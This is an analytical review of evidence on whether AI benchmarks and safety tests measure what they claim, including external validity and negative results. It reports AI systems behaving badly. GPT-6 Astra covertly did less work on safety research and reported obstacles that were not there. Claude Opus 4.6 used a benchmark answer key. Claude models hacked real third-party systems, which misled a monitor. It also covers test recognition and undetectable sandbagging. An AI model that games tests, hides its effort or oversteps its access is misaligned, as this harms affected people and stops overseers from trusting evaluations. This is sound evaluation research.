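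The designers defined their target in 78.2% of the papers, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. In 53.4% of the papers the designers gave evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and in 16.0% they used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The reviewers accepted weak evidence, such as a designer's suggestion that the tasks captured what users want. But a benchmark can work even if nobody has justified it. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a well-known set of maths problems, a generally valid measure of performance on school maths. However, models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. The researchers also want more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

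Branford and Kraft draw a harsher conclusion from the review: the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review can't establish that, because the experts recorded what designers reported and did not check whether the scores predicted anything. The review's percentages are also approximate. Two experts coded 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

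The review ends in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. A much smaller recent check was no more encouraging. In its latest round of reviews, the research group Epoch AI verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Measurement theorists have expected such results since the 1950s. A provider whose system has a well-defined purpose can often avoid the problem, as the maker of eye-screening software does by relying on a clinical definition. Safety margins would require extra work, because a provider that uses an existing benchmark will usually have to estimate the benchmark's random error itself. Critics of pre-market tests can cite the review to argue that a score does not prove safety. But counting cases of manipulation after release also requires a definition of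 manipulation.

### Which capabilities the benchmarks cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how much of the Code's list popular benchmarks cover. They chose five benchmarks that seemed relevant to the list from those that five leading developers reported using in public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very difficult expert questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, too many for people to classify.

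Researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, marking every capability and propensity each question tested. They compared three language models' labels with their own and picked the model that agreed best, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its chance-corrected agreement with the researchers was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then labelled all the questions, and the researchers grouped the labels under the Code's four mandatory risks.

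| Risk | Labels that count towards the risk | Labels for the most directly relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 for manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 31 for offensive hacking |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 17 for knowledge of such weapons |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0 for evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

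In Prandi and colleagues' analysis, only 642 labels, equal to about 0.3% of the questions, concern manipulation itself. They report that questions relevant to harmful manipulation make up 88.2% of the total and conclude that the industry can measure misinformation and stereotyping well, but the 88.2% figure is a misleading measure of coverage. Most of it comes from labels for hallucination and bias, and one question can have several labels. The labelling model also classified ordinary exam questions as tests of hallucination, because a wrong answer is a false statement.

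The low figures are also uncertain. Based on the labelling model's count, a random sample of 597 questions would contain on average 0.05 questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the model's good agreement with researchers is almost no evidence that it recognises such questions. The zeros are still plausible because most of the benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, which are a poor way to test whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor.

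The choice of benchmarks is a bigger weakness. Prandi and colleagues excluded tests of coding and mathematics, although programming skill is relevant to both hacking and AI research. They also left out SecureBio, which their own survey lists among the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and confidential evaluations by outside specialists, on the grounds that these evaluations are not part of public accountability. The study therefore shows that a provider could not demonstrate compliance using these six benchmarks alone, but not that the missing capabilities go untested. Under the Code, providers are also expected to go well beyond exam questions.

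Developers and researchers have since built more specialised tests. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and acknowledges that the test cannot measure performance above that level. OpenAI also designed an evaluation, based on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, to check whether people can trust the model with delegated tasks. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tests a set of risky behaviours. To check that the results are stable, the researchers repeat the same prompt, then change details that should not matter, and see whether the model's choices change.

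A perfect score is another problem for supporters of safety margins. It shows that a model has reached every tier defined by that test, so a cautious provider can act on it. But the Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and a test with no harder tasks cannot be used to define one. Two models with nearly perfect scores may also differ widely. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test, but their scores were 18.7 percentage points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a new benchmark for materials research.

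Gaps in the Code's list hardly affect the assessment of a hiring tool for its defined purpose, because an employer does not need to know whether the tool can copy itself to another computer. They matter more to those who want developers to prove that a model is safe. A developer could not prove this with public benchmarks, so it would have to build tests and give the authority enough access to check them. Measurement theorists would add that the authority should read the test questions, because a category labelled "harmful manipulation" may consist mostly of questions from school exams.

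### Whether tests of the same thing agree

Even full coverage would be of limited use if tests with the same label measured different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers wanted to measure. They checked whether tests of the same thing ranked the models alike, and whether tests of different things agreed less. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or formatting problems distorted them.

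Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same property often ranked models differently. Among tests of bias, for example, and among tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, many pairs of rankings had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks did poorly at distinguishing one capability from another. Rankings from reasoning tests agreed with those from knowledge tests about as well as with those from other reasoning tests. In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

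The most troubling case for regulation is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One question mentions only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In line with this, models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that recent commercial releases often give this accuracy score as their only bias result. BBQ also supplied 96.4% of the questions on discriminatory bias that Prandi and colleagues counted.

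A model that reasons better could therefore look less biased on BBQ without treating anyone more fairly. The provider of a hiring tool can instead submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the scores. This is easier for a tool with a defined purpose than for a general-purpose model, because the provider knows which decisions to examine.

Some tests did measure what their labels named. Designers created over-refusal tests to catch models that refuse harmless requests, which ordinary refusal tests miss. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, and Desai and colleagues needed two separate traits to predict the answers well. So designers can separate two qualities if they are clear about the difference from the start.

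Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement among safety tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because bias may consist of several largely separate things. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which may explain why reasoning and knowledge looked so similar. Measurement theorists think a provider should settle these questions before it uses a score. The capability results give some support to the case for margins, because the choice of test matters less if many tests rank models alike, though this agreement doesn't show that any of them measures danger. Those who distrust pre-market tests object that a provider could choose the bias test on which its model does well.

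### Whether scores predict results on other tests

A regulator may not need a separate name for every ability if scores predict how a model will perform on new tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that fair and accurate regulation of AI capabilities needs scores that both help explain why a model can do certain tasks and predict whether it can do related new ones.

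In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested the two separately and got opposite answers. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 421 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on twelve benchmarks. Four of these were economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use tools. The main analysis used only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and reported which ones failed.

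In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own after accounting for the general tendency of good models to do well at everything. He looked for factors, hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together, and kept only those that explained more than a factor extracted from random numbers would. After he adjusted for release dates, only one factor met this standard. On this evidence, the economic benchmarks do not measure a separate ability.

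For the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. The simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, so the benchmarks contain some information that a single index misses.

The two results are compatible because one test is harder to pass than the other. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be strong to stand out from random noise, but a small gain in prediction is easier to detect. The second result is also less certain, because the simple average did better when Zhu predicted the scores with methods based on decision trees, though those methods fitted these data less well. He recommends running both tests and reporting which one a benchmark has passed.

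The 77% is strong evidence that benchmarks have some value. Part of it reflects general progress, since release dates and model scale alone explained 46%. The eleven predictors also included the other economic benchmarks, so the result does not show how well academic exams alone would predict professional work. *FrontierMat* reports that the same model came first among five in 97% of 10,000 redraws of its problem set. The ranking therefore does not depend on a few problems that happened to favor that model, though it may still reflect the wrong ability.

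Supporters of safety margins have the most to gain from good predictions, because a provider could use known scores to estimate an unknown one. But the error is still large for a decision near a threshold. In Zhu's analysis, the simple average was typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. If models' scores on the invented hacking test had a standard deviation of 20 points, the error would be about 9 points, nearly the whole 10-point allowance for what testers might have missed.

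Measurement theorists can accept Zhu's forecast without accepting that the index measures a real attribute called intelligence. A company assessing a tool for a defined purpose would do better to test the tool directly for that purpose, since it has the tool and can get relevant cases. Those who would rely on monitoring can point out that Zhu predicted scores on one test from scores on other tests. He leaves open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

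### What an average score hides

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scores depend on the way testers combine results. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models, and the top five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try.

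Those five models found at least one right answer in every family. But when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%, with individual results from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only about 88.5% of the time. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the error rates don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

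The risk determines which of the three figures an assessor needs. An attacker who can retry needs to succeed only once, so a provider working out a safety margin should look at the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one attempt. A hospital needs software that works every time, so it should ask for the share of tasks that the software solves consistently. Article 15 lets the provider of a high-risk system choose its accuracy metric, so a provider could truthfully advertise the single-try figure and omit the one the hospital needs most.

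*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) applies a similar idea to six existing benchmarks. It uses several wordings of each question to separate how much a model can answer from how reliably it answers. Measurement theorists would treat these as two attributes and score them separately. Critics of pre-market tests can add that even a small error rate produces many mistakes when a system is widely used. At 97% accuracy, a system makes 30,000 mistakes in a million answers.

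Epoch AI compared benchmark scores with performance on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it sets for people. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

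*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's November tests of newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. They often reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempt, faults that a benchmark with one correct answer per question would be unlikely to reveal.

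The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation. If the November round also had 11, weighted equally, a 17-point gap could come from two tasks on which one model succeeded completely and the other failed completely. That is too little evidence to conclude that Fable 5.2 is better at research work in general.

Still, the result does not contradict Zhu's. He predicted scores across 96 configurations of very different strength, and it is easier to tell a strong model from a weak one than to separate two of the best. Regulators of general-purpose models mostly have to decide about the best ones, where an index is least informative. The Code's rule on "similarly safe" models is vulnerable to this problem because it lets a provider skip outside testing partly on the basis of lightweight benchmarks. Two models with the same scores on those benchmarks could differ considerably in how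 much they can help an attacker.

Epoch's method starts from a specified job and an accepted human standard, much as the product-safety view recommends. It also provides the outside comparison that measurement theorists ask for. But it is expensive, and it is practical because a bad research article harms nobody. Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital to check its benchmark score, so they have to use simulations. Critics of pre-market tests can reasonably ask how closely a model's behaviour in a simulation matches its behaviour in use, especially if it can detect that it is being tested.

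## Does behaviour under test carry over to use?

A simulated break-in can measure the right skill and still mislead an assessor if the model behaves differently outside the test. The Code of Practice requires external validity for this reason. Real users may use a model in ways that testers did not foresee, and the model may respond differently when a situation looks like a test.

### Medical advice with and without real users

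In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference real users make. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

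The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers had registered this design and their analysis plan in advance. They later added two comparisons. In one, they gave the scenarios directly to the models, and in the other, they had another language model play the patient.

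| | Model alone | Model with a simulated patient | Model with a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

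Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message left out details the model needed. Participants also struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those participants put in their final answers. Two people described the brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

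Tests without real people did not predict these failures. The researchers also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The simulated patients were too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people.

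The result an assessor should use depends on the product. If a company sells a chatbot to the public for medical advice, its intended purpose includes use by untrained people, so the assessor should measure what those people achieve with it. If the software reads complete notes written by a doctor, the model's own accuracy is more informative, though the doctor may still ignore good advice or follow bad advice. The low scores should give a provider little reassurance about misuse, because a skilled attacker knows which details matter and could also correct some of the model's mistakes and do better than the model alone.

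The study is a limited guide to current products because its participants were not ill or frightened, and it ran in 2024 with models that are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users will benefit. They want developers and regulators to use trials with real people as a basis for testing before deployment in healthcare. Participants received £2.25 each, or roughly £3,000 in total, so cost is a weak reason to skip such a trial, at least for a chatbot.

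### The Evaluation Differential

A model can also behave differently because of the test itself. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of this. Testers give a model the same tasks in two kinds of context. One looks like a test, and the other looks like ordinary use. If *T* is the rate of some behaviour in the test-like context and *D* the rate in the deployment-like one, then

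Evaluation Differential = *T* − *D*

The measure covers one behaviour at a time, so a model might have a large differential for deception and none for coding skill. It records only whether the context changes what the model does, so nobody has to decide whether the model is "aware" of anything.

An average score is not enough to work out the differential. Suppose a tester runs equal numbers of tasks in both contexts and reports only the average, *A* = (*T* + *D*)/2. Any differential *d* that keeps both rates between 0% and 100% fits that average, with *T* = *A* + *d*/2 and *D* = *A* − *d*/2. With an average of 50%, one model might show the behaviour in every test and never in use, while another shows it half the time in both. More runs would make the average more precise but would not distinguish the two models. Many published scores are less informative still, because the testers ran no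 deployment-like tasks and measured only *T*.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example with invented figures. A model schemes in 5% of tests, and its provider claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases in use. Other evidence suggests that the differential, the test rate minus the rate in use, is about −20 percentage points because the model suppresses the behaviour when it is tested. The rate in use would then be about 5 − (−20), or 25%, which is two and a half times the claimed limit even though the test result is well under it. Any differential below −5 points would make the claim false. A safety margin could allow for this, but the provider would first have to know roughly how large the differential is.

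Tests can support some claims even when a model behaves very differently in use. If a provider says that a model can do something, one success in a test proves it. A claim about how often the model does it in use is weaker, because the test supports only a range. An assessor who knows the direction of the difference can still bound the rate. For example, if tests provoke a behaviour more than ordinary use does, the measured rate is an upper bound on the rate in use.

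An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, provides direct evidence that recognising a test can change a safety result. The researchers trained models to take fewer covert actions. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the measured rate fell, but the models also referred more often in their reasoning to being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed such reasoning and decreased when they introduced it, so part of the improvement probably came from recognising the tests. The experiment did not measure the rate in ordinary use, which differs from a test in many other ways.

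A model that recognises a test can also get an inflated capability score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and had found and used the answer key. Finding the key took considerable skill at web research, but the model couldn't use this method on customers' questions, which have no answer key.

### How well models recognise tests

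Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested in *EvalDetectBench* whether models can tell evaluations from ordinary use when asked. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, including chats and coding sessions. Twelve models each read the transcripts and answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the user seemed to want a result or to be measuring the model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

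The researchers summarised the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Recognition at this level could distort a test, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model classifies 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.8. It misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of the others. Testers would see misbehaviour in 2% of conversations and users in 8%. But a model that can recognise tests may not behave differently in them, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether these models do.

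The scores also depend on method. Models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best set for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, more than many of the gaps between models. Li and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound, since a model that fails to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

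The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures both prompted and unprompted recognition of tests (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). For unprompted recognition, it searches a model's output, and its reasoning where it has access, for any mention of being tested. For prompted recognition, it either shows a model two transcripts and asks which is more likely to be an evaluation, or asks at the end of a task whether the task was an evaluation.

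They also separate suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task. Their tests use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment. To make the simulation more convincing, they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They then ran ordinary tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code in the simulation and asked models to distinguish the simulated sessions from the real ones. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

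The same simulation was much less convincing when the task gave models an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. Models could distinguish these transcripts from real sessions, often noting that the situation was unusually sensitive. Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it reasoned first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

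Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They concede they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught. However, if a task makes a model suspect that it is being tested, this is less of a problem when the same kind of task also occurs in use, because the model would then be suspicious there too.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of tests of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The study did not check whether the model acted differently when it showed these signs. The problem may be getting worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in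 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

### Less work on safety research

A model's behaviour can also depend on what a task appears to be for. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on coding tasks when they looked like safety research. Staff had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), OpenAI then built pairs of tasks with technically identical code, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable.

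Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the other version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Excluding open refusals reduced Astra's gap only from 6 percentage points to 5. Also excluding runs in which the model explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help reduced it to 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt.

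That suggests that ethical doubt contributed to the lost work, but it doesn't prove it. The excluded runs may have involved the most sensitive tasks, on which Astra might have done less for some other reason. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, and it considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that an aligned model would have told the user that it did not want to help.

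For an assessor, the motive matters less than the size of the gap. A company that tested Astra on ordinary coding and then used it for safety research would overestimate how much of the research it would complete. If Astra were building safety tests, those tests might also be worse. The usual precaution of asking the model to be careful would not help, since that instruction widened the gap by half. Deliberate underperformance would also weaken any upper bound on a capability. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that it would probably be unable to detect such underperformance.

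### Tests that turned out to be real

Most concern about test recognition is that models will behave better in a test than in use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude models behaved dangerously in what they had been told was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the exercises.

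In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it had reached a replica of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so did not work.

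Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It based this partly on experiments that changed the evidence in a transcript and reran the model from that point. With the original evidence, Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's systems in about 69% of runs. Adding a record that showed the company was years old made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a more forceful instruction from the user reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

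Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, with an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. This time it was right, so the figures do not show how often the models would take such actions against a real target.

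The incidents make it harder to predict whether a model will behave better or worse in tests than in use. A model that takes more risks in a simulation will look worse in tests than it is in use, so its test results would overstate the risk. But that holds only if the model can tell a simulation from real use, and these models could not do so reliably. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe because they had never included a hacking exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

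Monitoring can fail in a similar way. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. Other monitors, including the live ones that Anthropic has since added, would have caught the incident.

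### Realistic tests, usage data and narrower claims

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and the UK institute's results show this can work. Its simulation of ordinary coding was nearly indistinguishable from real use. Greater realism also helped with the sabotage tasks. Sonnet 4.5 judged them less test-like than the standard Petri versions 74% of the time, and models less often mentioned being tested. But models could still tell the sabotage tasks from real use, and the evidence comes from models released in 2025. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its automated tester, because a model may notice that messages supposedly from people sound like they were written by a language model.

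Developers can also build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, has a new model reply to past conversations and uses the replies to predict how often it will misbehave after release. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in these replays as in actual use, unlike in traditional evaluations. In 8 of the 11 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did. It also beat a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 comparisons.

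The sample is small. Even if the two methods were equally good and the cases independent, the new one would do better in at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time. Selecting behaviours whose rates changed a lot also favours the new method, because the other method uses the previous model's rate as its prediction and is bound to do badly on them. Before release, a developer doesn't know which behaviours will change that much.

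Replaying conversations may also leave traces of the original model. Li and colleagues tested a technique that removes the last reply, or the last several messages, from a real conversation and has another model rewrite them. The original model's style still affected how test-like the conversation seemed, even after the new model had rewritten nine messages. Past conversations are also of limited use for predicting rare behaviour. If something happens once in a million conversations, a replay of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it.

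A third remedy is to make narrower claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE, which starts from the exact claim a provider wants to make. The auditor creates deployment-like versions of the test tasks and runs the same model on both. She then removes possible cues one at a time to see which ones change the result, much as Anthropic changed the evidence in its transcripts, and rewrites the claim to fit the results. Outsiders can do most of this without access to a model's internal workings.

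The provider of a medical chatbot could then claim that its model names a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given a complete written description, but not that it helps patients name one. The Validity Case from Mukundan and colleagues limits claims in a similar way. They point to voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which recommends that organisations respond when someone uses a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

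There is little evidence yet that TRACE improves decisions. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it only to published accounts of past cases and made no new measurements. They also acknowledge that developers could train models to do well on the cues and contexts that auditors use. If a task exists only as a test, the auditor has nothing to compare it with, and the claim remains undetermined.

Developers sometimes already have data on how a model behaves in use. OpenAI's employees use Astra for safety research, and the company searched its records of that work. In 0.25% of safety requests, the model's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of requests for capabilities research. The true rates may be higher, because in OpenAI's experiments Astra also did less work without stating any such decision. An assessor could ask for similar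 records when judging a model that helps with research. Providers don't permit customers to attack hospitals, so they won't have comparable records of that behaviour, and tests of it will remain much harder to check against use.

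## Can testing show that a dangerous capability is absent?

If a model breaks into a simulated hospital network once, that shows it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have had bad luck, too little computing time or the wrong tools, or it may not have tried. Sometimes the test itself is faulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that tests of AI agents rely on a lot of software, which can have bugs, so a low pass rate does not always reflect low ability.

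Much of the Code of Practice nevertheless depends on negative findings. A provider that places its model below a capability tier, even with a safety margin, is claiming that the model cannot do something. The strength of that claim depends partly on how many times testers tried to get the model to do it.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can exclude, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The upper bound is therefore the value at which

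(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. With no successes in 30 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and with none in 300, about 1%.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a side effect never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

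| True success rate | Chance of no success in 30 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 runs on average would thus fail all 300 test runs about 74% of the time. Such low rates matter because attackers may try far more often than testers did. If the success rate is 1%, which 300 failures only just rule out, 1,000 attempts after release would produce ten successes on average, and the chance of at least one would be above 99.99%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is still 63%.

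Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean results have some value. If a model produces no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, the odds that its harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of almost 14, which is strong evidence about a fairly common fault. The same result raises the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. To exclude a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 clean trials, three times the most that Kaur considers practical.

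Few developers publish enough for outsiders to do these calculations. In nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of harmful results and trials.

### When the true bound is higher

Test runs are often less independent than they look, because benchmark designers tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the others. Suppose 300 prompts come in 30 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent prompts. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run a single trial, because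 the whole campaign could fail for one reason.

The bound also covers only the kind of task tested. Three hundred failed attacks on Windows networks don't limit how often a model might succeed against Linux. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of the queries were ordinary, so the benchmark prompts may still be close to what attackers write. Nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

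People can also change the model after it is tested. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3. Meta tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but the test did not account for users who remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which is cheap.

The last assumption is that the model makes a full effort, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behavioural tests alone cannot solve this problem. A colour-blind person cannot read a number hidden in coloured dots, but a person with normal sight can pretend not to see it. Similarly, if a model can draw every distinction its evaluator can, it can also answer as if it drew fewer. If it imitates a weaker model exactly, testers cannot detect the pretence from its answers, however hard they try. Mahran concludes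 that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that it cooperated.

Mahran's proof shows what a model could do in principle. It assumes that the model knows what its evaluator can distinguish and can keep up the imitation. A real model might make mistakes that a more discerning evaluator, or several with different strengths, could catch. The proof also does not rule out methods that interfere with the model itself. Mahran cites work in which adding random noise to a model's parameters exposed abilities it had been hiding.

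### How far scores rise with more effort

Even a cooperative model can score well below its ability. In October 2026, AISI reported on protein models whose developers had filtered the training data as a safeguard. The filtering worked, but it might not stop someone who trained the models further. Testing only the released version could therefore miss capabilities that a user might add later.

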